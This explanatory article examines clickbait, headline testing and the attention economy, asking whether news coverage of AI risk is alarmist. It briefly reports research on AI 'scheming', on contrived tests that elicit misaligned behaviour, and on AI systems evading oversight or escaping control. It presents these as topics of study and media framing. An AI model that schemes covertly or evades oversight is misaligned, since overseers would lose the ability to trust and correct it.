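# Clickbait and the attention economy in news coverage of AI risk

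## What are clickbait and the attention economy, and what would count as distortion?

The attention economy is the competition for people's limited attention, which publishers and platforms sell to advertisers or turn into subscriptions and influence. Its most familiar product is clickbait, a headline or thumbnail that tries to get a click by promising more than the item delivers or by withholding the key fact. Both terms recur in a dispute over how news outlets, video creators and commentators cover the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics say that competition for readers rewards alarming coverage, which leads people to fear the wrong things or to be more afraid than they should be. Others find the coverage too comforting. Both criticisms depend on being able to tell distorted coverage from faithful coverage, which takes some care when the technology's dangers lie partly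 in the future.

### Scarce attention

The idea behind the attention economy predates the web and goes back to a talk by Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology who won the Nobel prize in economics seven years later. Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, began with a neighbour's pair of rabbits, in a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints. As the rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Simon argued that information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that is now much quoted.

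The reader therefore bears most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The result alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

Simon was thinking about organisations and said little about headlines. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes one of his examples, a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials could read everything they printed.

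Goldhaber (1997), in *The attention economy and the Net*, argued that economies organise themselves around whatever is scarce. Information is abundant online, so Goldhaber reasoned that people must compete for an audience's attention instead. Goldhaber expected this new economy to replace the money economy, but firms learned to convert attention into money. A 2025 review by the economists George Loewenstein and Zachary Wojtowicz, summarised by Conversable Economist (2025), describes attention as a commodity that people buy and sell, and notes that search engines and social media earn their revenue by attracting and redirecting it. The average person now spends about six and a half hours a day online.

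According to Festré and Garrouste (2015), economists took Simon's idea in two directions. Some study how to protect people from information overload, which was Simon's own concern. Others study how firms compete for an audience and make money from it. The dispute about AI news is about this competition.

### Clickbait and its neighbours

Critics use "clickbait" loosely, often for any story they dislike. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, define it narrowly as a headline or teaser that deliberately leaves out part of the information to make readers curious. They tested whether people could apply this definition consistently. Three annotators labelled 3,500 tweets from 18 Spanish-language news outlets, and their agreement was 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with between 0.36 and 0.73 in earlier efforts.

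By their definition, a headline announcing that a crocodile had eaten two sharks on an Australian beach is not clickbait, because it tells the whole story. A headline inviting readers to find out today's price of the dollar in Argentina is clickbait, even though the article answers the question exactly. Clickbait in this sense doesn't have to be false or disappointing, and respectable papers use it for serious news.

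In ordinary usage, clickbait also includes headlines that overpromise. A reader who sees only the headline "You won't believe what this chatbot told a doctor" is left with vague unease at most, while "Chatbots now outwit their makers", above an article that shows no such thing, leaves that reader with a false belief and no chance to correct it. *Click it or Leave it* (2026) reports that researchers also distinguish bait that exploits curiosity from "rage bait", which provokes outrage.

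*Differences in sensationalism in international news media reporting of COVID-19* (Przepiorkowski, Norzin and colleagues, 2025) describes sensationalism as presenting news as more extraordinary, interesting or relevant than the facts warrant, which a headline can do without withholding any information.

Hype, by contrast, exaggerates the good. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann argues that it inflates the benefits or promise of research, or the strength of the evidence for them, usually to create enthusiasm. Intemann considers it a failure of communication, which can occur even when the underlying science is sound and every sentence is literally true. Hype about AI tends to exaggerate what the systems can do or will soon do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats hype as overpromising about the future, which thrives on uncertainty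 while giving an illusion of certainty. Inflated claims about capability can feed fear as easily as hope, since a machine that can supposedly do anything could also harm people.

Accurate bad news fits none of these categories. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, a headline that plainly reports this will rightly frighten people. Readers' fear is therefore poor evidence of distortion.

### Framing and agenda-setting

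Coverage can mislead through what it selects, even when it exaggerates nothing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing a subject as picking out some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what to do. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as 400 people dying for certain.

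A real example from AI shows how much room a headline writer has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, assessed what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Three headlines followed:

- The legal blog Inside Privacy wrote that the document "examines" capabilities, risks and safeguards.
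- In CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, from a digital-policy project, the verb is "warns", and the headline goes on to mention "uneven risk management".
- Daily AI Bites' *The Alarm Bells Are Deafening* announced that "100+ AI Experts Confirm We Are Already Past The Point of No Return".

The legal blog's wording mentions no problem. CADE's wording mentions uneven management, which suggests a remedy because people can make management more even, while the last headline's point of no return implies that nothing can be done. The last headline also misrepresents the experts. Inside Privacy reports that their views on loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, vary widely. The security professionals' association ASIS adds that some experts call it implausible while others think it likely enough to matter. A writer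 could just as easily have drawn the headline "Experts call loss of AI control implausible" from the same passage, which would reassure readers by leaving out the experts who disagree.

Entman observes that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. But readers may not adopt that frame, because they bring their own beliefs to what they read.

Agenda-setting concerns which subjects get covered. The political scientist Bernard Cohen remarked in 1963 that the press is much better at telling readers what to think about than what to think. McCombs and Shaw tested this during the 1968 American presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with the emphasis in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served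 the town. The correlation was 0.967 for major news items. They cautioned that a correlation does not prove that the media set the agenda. If the media do, an outlet that published a hundred accurate stories about rogue machines and none about wages might leave its readers with a lopsided list of worries, even though no single story had misled them.

### The risks in question

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or soon could, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. The work of Bengio and colleagues covers both. Computer Weekly highlights its discussion of cyber attacks, manipulation and the share of income that goes to workers, while ASIS mentions fabricated information and misleading medical advice.

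The border between the two groups is not always clear. ASIS describes loss of control as including cases where regaining control would be expensive and cases where it would be impossible, and only the latter could amount to an existential catastrophe. A program that runs on a company's network until engineers manage to shut it down has also escaped control, so a headline writer can switch between these meanings without writing anything false.

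Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI system that goes against what its developers or users intended. The term doesn't imply malice or consciousness. Some of what researchers know about it comes from contrived tests, which are artificial scenarios built to find out whether a model can be made to behave badly. Like a car crash test, such a test reveals something important about the model but doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

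Researchers disagree about how much the tests establish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) examines research into AI "scheming", roughly the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, and argues that it repeats errors from 1960s and 1970s studies that claimed to find language in apes. It also remarks that the popular press often reports claims of scheming with fanfare. It criticizes the research methods, and expressly does not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models.

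### Four kinds of distortion

Distortion is a gap between what coverage leads people to believe and what the evidence supports. Distorted coverage can be too alarming or too reassuring, and it can mislead people about the size, kind or cause of a risk, or about how certain the evidence is.

Coverage can distort the size of a risk, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An outlet can present a remote danger as imminent or dismiss a growing one as a fad.

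Coverage gets the kind of risk wrong when it presents one danger as another. When a chatbot invents a medical dosage, that is a reliability failure, and a story that describes it as an early sign of machines revolting will leave readers asking for the wrong remedy. So will a story that treats evidence of a system evading oversight as a silly chatbot mistake.

Intemann's example of distorted certainty comes from medicine. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that a stem cell experiment which had helped a stroke patient to walk had "stunned" researchers. The trial had eighteen patients and could test only for safety, as the article acknowledged. But the article emphasized the recoveries and the safety of the procedure, even though six of the eighteen patients had serious adverse effects afterwards. Intemann thinks lay readers would probably have believed the evidence was stronger than it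 was. News coverage of AI distorts certainty in the same way when it presents a single contrived test as proof of how models behave in general. It makes the opposite error when it treats a lack of proof that AI is dangerous as proof that it is safe.

Distortion of cause is the kind most specific to AI. Writers easily slip into human-like language when they describe a system that converses, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) cites the argument that such language shapes whom people hold responsible and whom they trust. "The chatbot lied to a customer" directs attention to a machine's supposed intention, while "The company put a chatbot that invents refund rules in charge of refunds" directs it to a human decision. Referring to an AI system's goals is sometimes the shortest accurate way to describe what it does. It becomes distortion when the focus on a machine's motive draws attention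 away from the people who trained, tested and released it. A company can also distort the cause by blaming a careless user for behavior that came from the system's training.

### Applying the yardstick

When a story is based on a document, checking the story against it is fairly mechanical. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* compared British universities' press releases from 2011, and the news stories that followed, with the underlying journal articles. Between 33 and 40 per cent of the releases contained exaggerated statements. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the release did not. Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, though an observational study cannot show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

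This method measures how faithfully a news story reports its source, but the source may be wrong. If the critics of scheming research are right, a reporter could summarise some papers in that field accurately and still mislead readers.

Distortion is harder to identify in forecasts, because there is no agreed finding to compare them with. When specialists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from negligible to substantial, an outlet can fairly be accused of hiding that range, but not of missing the correct figure. Quoting each camp once doesn't guarantee fair coverage, since the camps may differ greatly in size or in the quality of their arguments. Intemann raises a similar objection to studies that detect hype by comparing how often benefits and risks are mentioned, because sometimes the risks really are smaller and deserve less space. On this view, deciding what counts as an exaggeration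 always involves a judgment about what the audience needs the information for. An emergency planner may want to hear about a one-in-twenty danger that someone choosing a phone can ignore.

Whether an article distorted a risk depends on what its writer could have known at the time, not on what happened later. A forecast that gives a disaster a one-in-ten chance may be sound even if the disaster never happens. Early coverage of COVID-19 shows the same difficulty when the disaster does happen. Przepiorkowski and colleagues examined 502 articles from the week after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and judged 155 of them sensational. Among the themes they recorded in those articles were the threat that the virus would spread worldwide and the claim that it was less dangerous than influenza and the panic was unjustified. Six weeks later the organisation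 was calling the outbreak a pandemic. The frightening articles had been right about the spread and the calming ones badly wrong, but in the first week of February the evidence supported neither confident predictions nor confident reassurance.

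## How does attention earn money, and what does that do to headlines?

The charge that competition for readers distorts news about AI depends on the claim that alarming headlines earn more money than calm ones. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that advertising gives journalists a financial reason to sensationalise AI because fear, outrage and moral polarisation keep users coming back. Parts of the claim can be tested because publishers have run more than a million experiments on their own headlines, and the results are more mixed than the slogan "fear sells" suggests.

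### From a glance to revenue

Publishers count an impression each time a page or feed delivers a headline to someone's screen. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click, and it is usually low. It was about 1.5 per cent on Upworthy, the American site studied in much of the research on this subject. Many of the people who didn't click probably never saw the headline. Matias, Munger and colleagues report in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (2021) that Upworthy sometimes placed the headlines it was testing at the bottom of a page and counted an impression whether or not the visitor scrolled that far.

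A click opens a page with advertisements, and advertisers typically pay per thousand views. Suppose a publisher shows a headline a million times, 1.5 per cent of those impressions lead to a click, and a thousand page views bring in $10 (an invented price, and real ones vary widely). The headline then brings in 15,000 visits and $150. The publisher earns about the same whether readers finish the article or leave after two paragraphs feeling cheated.

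Clicks also lead to subscriptions. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) likens clicks to the wide end of a funnel. If one visitor in 2,000 subscribes at $100 a year, the same 15,000 visits bring in seven or eight subscribers and about $750. In this made-up example, subscriptions bring in five times as much as advertising. They also carry a different risk, because a subscriber who feels misled can cancel.

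Video creators depend on a platform for both their audience and much of their income. YouTube, for example, sells the advertisements that run with a video and gives the creator a share of the money. The thumbnail and title serve as the headline, but the platform decides how many people see them. Its recommendations depend partly on how long people watch as well as whether they click, so a creator has to keep viewers watching after they click. Many creators also earn money from sponsors and paying fans. Commentators on platforms that pay little or nothing for views can use the attention to build a following, then later sell their followers a newsletter, a book or a course.

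### How a headline test works

In a headline test, an editor writes two or more headlines for the same story, and software shows each one to randomly chosen visitors and counts the clicks. Since only the headline differs, any difference in clicks too large to be luck must come from the wording. Chartbeat, which sells testing software to news sites, shows the leading headline to more visitors and names a winner once the difference is statistically clear.

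Headline testing is now routine at large outlets. According to Chartbeat's *Does headline testing lose value over time?*, some sites run more than 1,000 tests a week, and the editor's original headline loses in about 65 per cent of tests. Hagar and colleagues studied 140,918 Chartbeat tests run on 293 English-language sites between 2015 and 2020. The median winner had a click-through rate 23 per cent above the average for its test.

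Some of that gain is luck. Publishers had repeated 4,698 of the tests with exactly the same headlines. The winner changed in 26 per cent of the repeats with two headlines and almost 44 per cent of those with four. An editor who always picks the headline with the highest number will therefore often pick one that won by chance. Hagar and colleagues warn that newsrooms may draw the wrong lessons from such results and adopt ways of writing that don't work.

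Upworthy, which started in 2012 with the aim of bringing large audiences to "stuff that matters", took headline testing further than anyone else at the time. It ran tests for every article. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then picked the most promising to test. They watched the clicks on a dashboard, stopped the test when they had seen enough, and usually published the headline that was ahead. For one story, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew clicks from 1.20 per cent of impressions, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew clicks from 0.27 per cent.

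By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, and other publishers had begun to copy its style. In 2015 one of its founders apologised for having "kind of" broken the internet. Upworthy's headlines did well while Facebook promoted items that got many clicks, but its traffic fell away when Facebook gave more weight to likes, comments and reading time, as Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen recount in *The evolution of online news headlines* (2025).

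Publishers can also judge headlines by "quality clicks", a count meant to exclude visits that end in disappointment. Chartbeat's *Optimize headlines, engage audiences with data-informed experimentation* recommends this measure. It reports that when a new headline beat the original, it brought 78 per cent more clicks on average, and that testing brought 71 per cent more quality clicks. These are a vendor's own figures, but they suggest that most winning headlines don't win by misleading readers.

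Publishers may soon be able to do much of their headline testing without readers. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a small language model on Upworthy's click records. On 2,892 pairs of headlines it had not seen, the model picked the winner 86.5 per cent of the time. Without that training, the same model was right 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Jung and An used only pairs with a clear winner, all from one site, so everyday accuracy would be lower. Hagar and colleagues' older model, which covered hundreds of sites, was right 61 per cent of the time on tests with two headlines. Still, such a tool would let a small outlet with too few visitors for a proper test choose its headlines by predicted clicks.

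### Does fear sell?

The best-known evidence comes from *Negativity drives online news consumption*, in which Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 randomised tests from Upworthy. The tests included about 105,000 headline variants and recorded 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million impressions. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before they had access to this part of the data. They used a standard dictionary to count the negative words in each headline, most commonly "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and compared headlines for the same story. Their main estimates come from the 12,448 tests that had more than one version of the headline.

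In an Upworthy headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, so its readers had not come for bad news.

The 2.3 per cent is a relative change. The base click rate is 1.54 per cent (all clicks divided by all impressions), and one more negative word raises it to about 1.58 per cent. That adds about 350 clicks per million impressions, worth $3.50 at the hypothetical price of $10 per thousand views, which is too little to give an editor a reason to distort a story.

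Robertson and colleagues also looked at four emotions separately, expecting words linked to sadness, fear and anger to attract clicks and words linked to joy to put readers off. Each figure below is the change in the odds of a click when the share of a headline's words linked to that emotion rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much headlines vary.

| Emotion | Expected effect on clicks | Observed effect |
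|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More | 0.7% more |
| Fear | More | 0.7% fewer |
| Anger | More | No clear effect |
| Joy | Fewer | 0.9% fewer |

The most cited study behind the claim that "fear sells" found that fear words slightly reduced clicks. The data on anger were inconclusive, so they don't show that anger has no effect. In a further analysis that had not been planned in detail beforehand, combinations of emotions such as outrage and disapproval were associated with higher click-through rates.

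The fear result relies on counting words, which is a crude way to detect emotion because a headline can frighten people without using a frightening word. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about what readers felt. They also point out that clicking is private and sharing is public. Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to sharing, and people may pass on a warning that they would not choose to read. But this study doesn't support the claim that frightening headlines about AI win more clicks. If its results carry over to AI, there is better evidence that "Company got its chatbot badly wrong" would make money than that "Scientists fear AI catastrophe" would.

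Group identity seems to matter more than negativity alone. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines with 164 million impressions. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3 per cent, language about group identity alone by 5.9 per cent, and the two together by 9.9 per cent, close to their sum. Negativity about a group the reader didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for negativity about the reader's own group.

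That gives outlets a reason to present a subject as a conflict between camps. AI coverage has many such conflicts to draw on, such as technology billionaires against workers, or "doomers" (people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe) against "accelerationists" (people who want to build it faster). Such a headline can distort the cause of a problem, or how much experts disagree, without exaggerating the danger.

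### How a small edge adds up

An advantage worth $3.50 can still change what the public reads, because publishers select thousands of headlines. In the tests that Robertson and colleagues kept, the average headline had about 3,800 impressions and 52 clicks. One more negative word adds about 1.2 clicks, but chance typically moves the gap between two such headlines by around ten, so an editor would never notice the word's effect.

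If two headlines are otherwise equally attractive, the one with an extra negative word will win about 55 of every 100 tests. Over 1,000 tests, an outlet that always publishes the winner will run about 550 of the more negative headlines and 450 of the others.

The tilt toward negative headlines grows if writers learn from the headlines that win tests. If each new batch had the same mix of styles as the last batch's winners, and tests paired headlines at random, the more negative style would go from half of all headlines to roughly 70 per cent after ten rounds. This could happen even if nobody involved preferred bad news or knew that negative words help. The figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, because real headlines differ in many ways at once, which weakens the effect of any single word, and writers don't copy so mechanically.

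Nickl and colleagues call this mechanism cultural selection, and they looked for evidence of it in about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. Their sample included the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and the Australian broadcaster ABC. Headlines became longer and more negative, with more pronouns and more words such as "why" and "what". These changes appeared in outlets of different countries, political leanings and levels of quality.

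This fits the idea that competition for clicks changes how journalists write, but it doesn't prove it, because, as Nickl and colleagues stress, a trend over time can reflect many causes. In its summary of their work, the German science news service idw lists the falling cost of online publishing and a general change in style as other possible causes. The events being covered may also have become worse, since the period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic.

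### Other sites and other readers

All the Upworthy tests ran between January 2013 and April 2015, on one site with an unusual style. Readers seem to have tired of that style even during those years. Robertson and colleagues estimate that the odds of a click fell by about 27 per cent for each standard deviation increase in the site's age, a far larger change than any choice of words produced.

Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that 22 per cent of its tests had probably not assigned readers properly at random, most likely because a server had stored one version of a page and sent it to everyone for a while. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

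There is even less evidence about AI headlines. Robertson and colleagues sorted the headlines into seven topics, including entertainment, parenting, and government and the economy, but none was technology. The last test ended more than seven years before the release of ChatGPT. No published headline test appears to deal specifically with stories about AI, so people who say that alarm about AI wins clicks are extrapolating from stories about other subjects.

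Negative headlines don't attract more clicks everywhere, so extrapolating is risky. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world and finds that negative wording had no effect on average, though results differed widely between platforms. Hagar and colleagues had found that negative headlines did slightly better on the 293 sites they studied, but the correlation was only 0.028, where 1 is a perfect match. The words "this" and "here", typical of clickbait that withholds the key fact, were somewhat better predictors, though also weak. Negativity does seem to work on some sites. At four titles owned by the publisher DPG Media, the analytics firm smartocto found that negative words influenced click rates more than any other feature it examined.

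To explain the differences, the preprint reports five further experiments with 8,369 participants. The effect of negative language depended on why people were reading. Readers who wanted credible information tended to see it as an attempt to manipulate them and became less interested, even when the subject was important. Among readers who wanted enjoyment, the same language could make a story more attractive. Results differed between platforms because the platforms attracted different audiences. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, also followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences in how strongly individuals were attracted to negative news.

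Social media complicate this further because a platform can reward several kinds of behaviour. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined 6.1 million Facebook posts published by 97 news organisations in six countries between 2020 and 2024. Negative posts got about 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than other posts, and were shared about as often. By contrast, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people shared negative articles more, though this varied between sites and platforms. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the first study measured how people engaged with posts that outlets had already put on Facebook, while the second looked at readers who shared articles from news sites themselves. Sharing from a news site takes more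 effort and perhaps stronger feelings.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than *Dream machine* makes. Negative headlines attract some audiences and put off others, and hostility towards another group seems to draw more attention than fear does. Determining whether AI coverage is mostly negative requires separately measuring the coverage itself.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments took place on publishers' own websites, where fewer people now get their news. The Reuters Institute at Oxford runs a large annual survey of news audiences. Its press release for the 2026 edition, *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026), describes news as more dependent on platforms, video and individual creators, and harder to make money from. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as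 trust falls to record low* (2026), social media and video networks now reach 54 per cent of people with news and have overtaken news organisations' own sites and apps for the first time. Trust in news has dropped to 37 per cent, the lowest since 2015.

Search has become a less reliable source of visitors. Google now often places an AI-written answer above its links, so people can read it without visiting the sites it came from. In *2026 Digital News Report*, its summary of the survey, the Serbian journalists' association NUNS attributes a 33 per cent worldwide drop in news sites' visits from search to these AI answers. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as the move to video. Publishers expect visits from search to nearly halve within three years.

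Chatbots pose the same threat on a smaller scale. About 10 per cent of people use them for news, though Press Gazette puts the share at only 6 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in Britain. According to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), many users ask follow-up questions or request a simpler explanation. Those who get what they need may never open the original article.

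Losing search visitors hurts some kinds of headline more than others. Readers have little reason to click on the Argentine headline that left out today's price of the dollar once a search page displays the price. A plain explanation of what an AI safety test found is also easy to summarise. Exclusive reporting and a distinctive voice are harder to replace, and so is a story that reaches people through a social feed before they search for anything. A publisher who loses search traffic thus has a reason to invest in original work, but also to write for the feed, where a story about AI competes with everything else on the screen. The publisher's choice will probably depend on what the outlet can afford.

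Earning money from video takes more than a good title. Jung and An also tested whether a model could predict people's response to short videos from text alone. Training on real behaviour improved its predictions of likes by 20 percentage points, but no text-only method did much better than chance at predicting how long people watched. So a good title can win a click, but it reveals little about whether viewers will stay. To keep them watching, a creator needs pace, personality or suspense. In a long video about AI, this can mean explaining patiently or keeping the frightening possibility open until the end.

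According to NUNS, 27 per cent of people get news from influencers, or 45 per cent counting creators who only sometimes discuss current events. Many creators have no editor to tone down a thumbnail, and their income depends on how each upload performs.

Newsletters and podcasts depend more on habit. Newsletter subscribers have already chosen the writer, and although a subject line still has to get them to open the email, a misleading one may make them unsubscribe. Podcast listeners mostly follow a show and hear whatever comes next, so the title of a single episode matters less. Writers and hosts in both formats benefit from keeping their audience, so they have reason to be accurate if the audience wants accuracy, and to repeat a particular view of AI, whether gloomy or dismissive, if the audience came for that.

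Subscription outlets have the best commercial reason for restraint. Many people who pay for news plausibly want credible information, and negative language put off readers with that motive in the experiments. The link to subscribers is an inference, because the experiments sorted people by their motives for reading, not by whether they paid. But subscription outlets still need clicks to find new customers, and many also sell advertising.

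Subscriptions cannot change the incentives for the whole market, because in most countries only 10 to 20 per cent of people pay for news, a share that has hardly moved. Everyone else may still see a subscription outlet's headlines in a feed or a search result, but a paywall stops them from reading the article. If the reporter explains in the fourth paragraph that a model's alarming behaviour came from a contrived test, only subscribers will see the explanation.

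## Is news coverage of AI risk in fact alarmist?

Outlets might gain from alarming headlines, but that doesn't show how often they publish them. Researchers measure this with content analyses, in which people or software sort a large sample of stories by tone or subject. In every sample, frightening stories about AI are a minority, and stories about human extinction are a very small one. The researchers' conclusions look incompatible, though their figures conflict much less. One group found persistent fear in the headlines, another found leading newspapers cautious, and a review of older research found that reporters mostly repeat the industry's promises.

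### One headline in ten

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (Samuel, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that coverage is alarmist. The Rutgers-led team analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and reports persistent use of fearful language, which it thinks makes people resist AI and harms the science. A version of the abstract in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) goes further and calls the use of such language "systematic".

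The preprint version, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), draws on 69,080 headlines collected from Google News and dated November 2020 to February 2024. Human readers labelled a random sample of 12,000 and marked 1,284 of them, or 10.7 per cent, as fear-inducing.

Even that figure depends on a broad definition, since a headline counted if it evoked fear, worry, anxiety or concern. "OpenAI aiming to create AI as smart as humans, helped by funds from Microsoft" qualified, although many readers would take it as business news. The preprint also lists "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "responsible AI" among the phrases that promote fear, although a company that announces a responsible-AI policy presumably wants to reassure people. But one of the largest sources in the sample was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. Companies seldom issue frightening press releases about their own products,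 so the share among headlines written by journalists may be higher than 10.7 per cent.

Samuel and colleagues accept that fearful headlines may be a small part of the total. The preprint compares them to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, which kills despite its size. But the comparison assumes that a fearful headline affects readers far more than a cheerful one, and the team studied headlines, not readers. (A Dutch study that linked coverage to a survey panel bears on this more directly.)

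Coverage could also seem to have become more frightening for a simpler reason, which is that there was more of it. The sample contains 13,952 headlines from 2022 and 34,527 from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. If 10.7 per cent were fear-inducing in both years, the number of fear-inducing headlines would have more than doubled, from about 1,500 to about 3,700, without any change in the tone of coverage. According to the preprint, its labels can't be used to determine whether the share itself rose.

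### Cautious newspapers and credulous ones

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied far fewer stories in more depth. Three trained graduate students read 208 full articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article stressed benefits or costs (including risks, problems and limitations). Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent.

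The lead for benefits comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half the articles and stressed benefits in 58 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent at the *New York Times* and 29 per cent at the *Washington Post*. If each paper counted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42 per cent to 40.

Few of the drawbacks the articles mentioned were frightening. Over half of all the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, for instance that systems could be clunky and erratic. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and only a few raised a threat to humanity's existence. Most articles contained neither grand promises about AI nor complaints that it had failed to live up to them, but the complaints were more common than the promises.

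The study appeared in 2026, but the articles it examined predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The three newspapers were then publishing much less about AI than they did in 2023, and terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared. The study therefore shows that leading newspapers were cautious when AI received less coverage, but not how they have covered it since.

Its most useful finding may be that an article's tone varied greatly with whether the reporter quoted people involved in developing or selling the AI product under discussion.

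| People quoted | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Some of this probably reflects the kind of story being covered. A reporter covering a product launch has more reason to call the company than anyone else, so adding a critic wouldn't necessarily have turned a favourable article into a critical one. Vicsek and colleagues also point out that university researchers can have a stake because they may be describing their own systems and hoping for funding. Some journalists supplied the criticism themselves. When the *New York Times* quoted only people with a stake, it still stressed drawbacks in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

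Older research suggests that news coverage of AI widely depended on the industry. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reviews this research. A 2018 study of British media found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Researchers in Canada found that outlets treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies from various countries found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively. Nielsen concludes that reporters often take claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, at face value.

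People in the technology industry often have the opposite impression, and several have complained to Nielsen about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented what she calls an "AI panic", journalism that emphasises possible extinction and so diverts attention from discrimination and other present problems. Nielsen agrees that there is plenty of such sensational coverage, but finds uncritical coverage more typical. Most of the studies behind that judgement predate the boom in generative AI. Early research after the boom began found that British headlines alternated between great promise and warnings of imminent danger.

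Alarm and industry hype can also occur in the same story. The headline about OpenAI's plan to match human intelligence is the sort of industry-led news that Nielsen describes, because it reports a company's ambition, and the Rutgers readers counted it as fear-inducing. Asking whether OpenAI could do what it promised would have made the story less flattering to the company and less frightening to readers.

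### Which dangers get the space

Two studies by the same researchers cover news from January 2022 to October 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos gathered 31,252 full articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They had the language model GPT-4o list every negative effect of AI that each article reported. The model found at least one negative effect in 12,385 of the articles, or about 40 per cent, and none in the rest.

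Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 42,853 news articles about AI from 27 countries and found that 16,312 reported a negative effect. Half of these (50.6 per cent) dealt with societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third (32.9 per cent) with legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Environmental risks appeared in 1.9 per cent and existential risks in 7.2 per cent, which is fewer than 3 per cent of the full sample.

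This figure is rough because GPT-4o did not sort the harms very well. Its labels scored 0.60 when compared with human readers' labels, where 1 is a perfect match, and it put about 15 per cent of the harms in a clearly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. Even if GPT-4o missed 30 per cent of the articles on existential risk, the true share would be about 4 per cent. The method may also overstate the prominence of such coverage, because an article that mentions extinction in one sentence counts as much as an article entirely about it.

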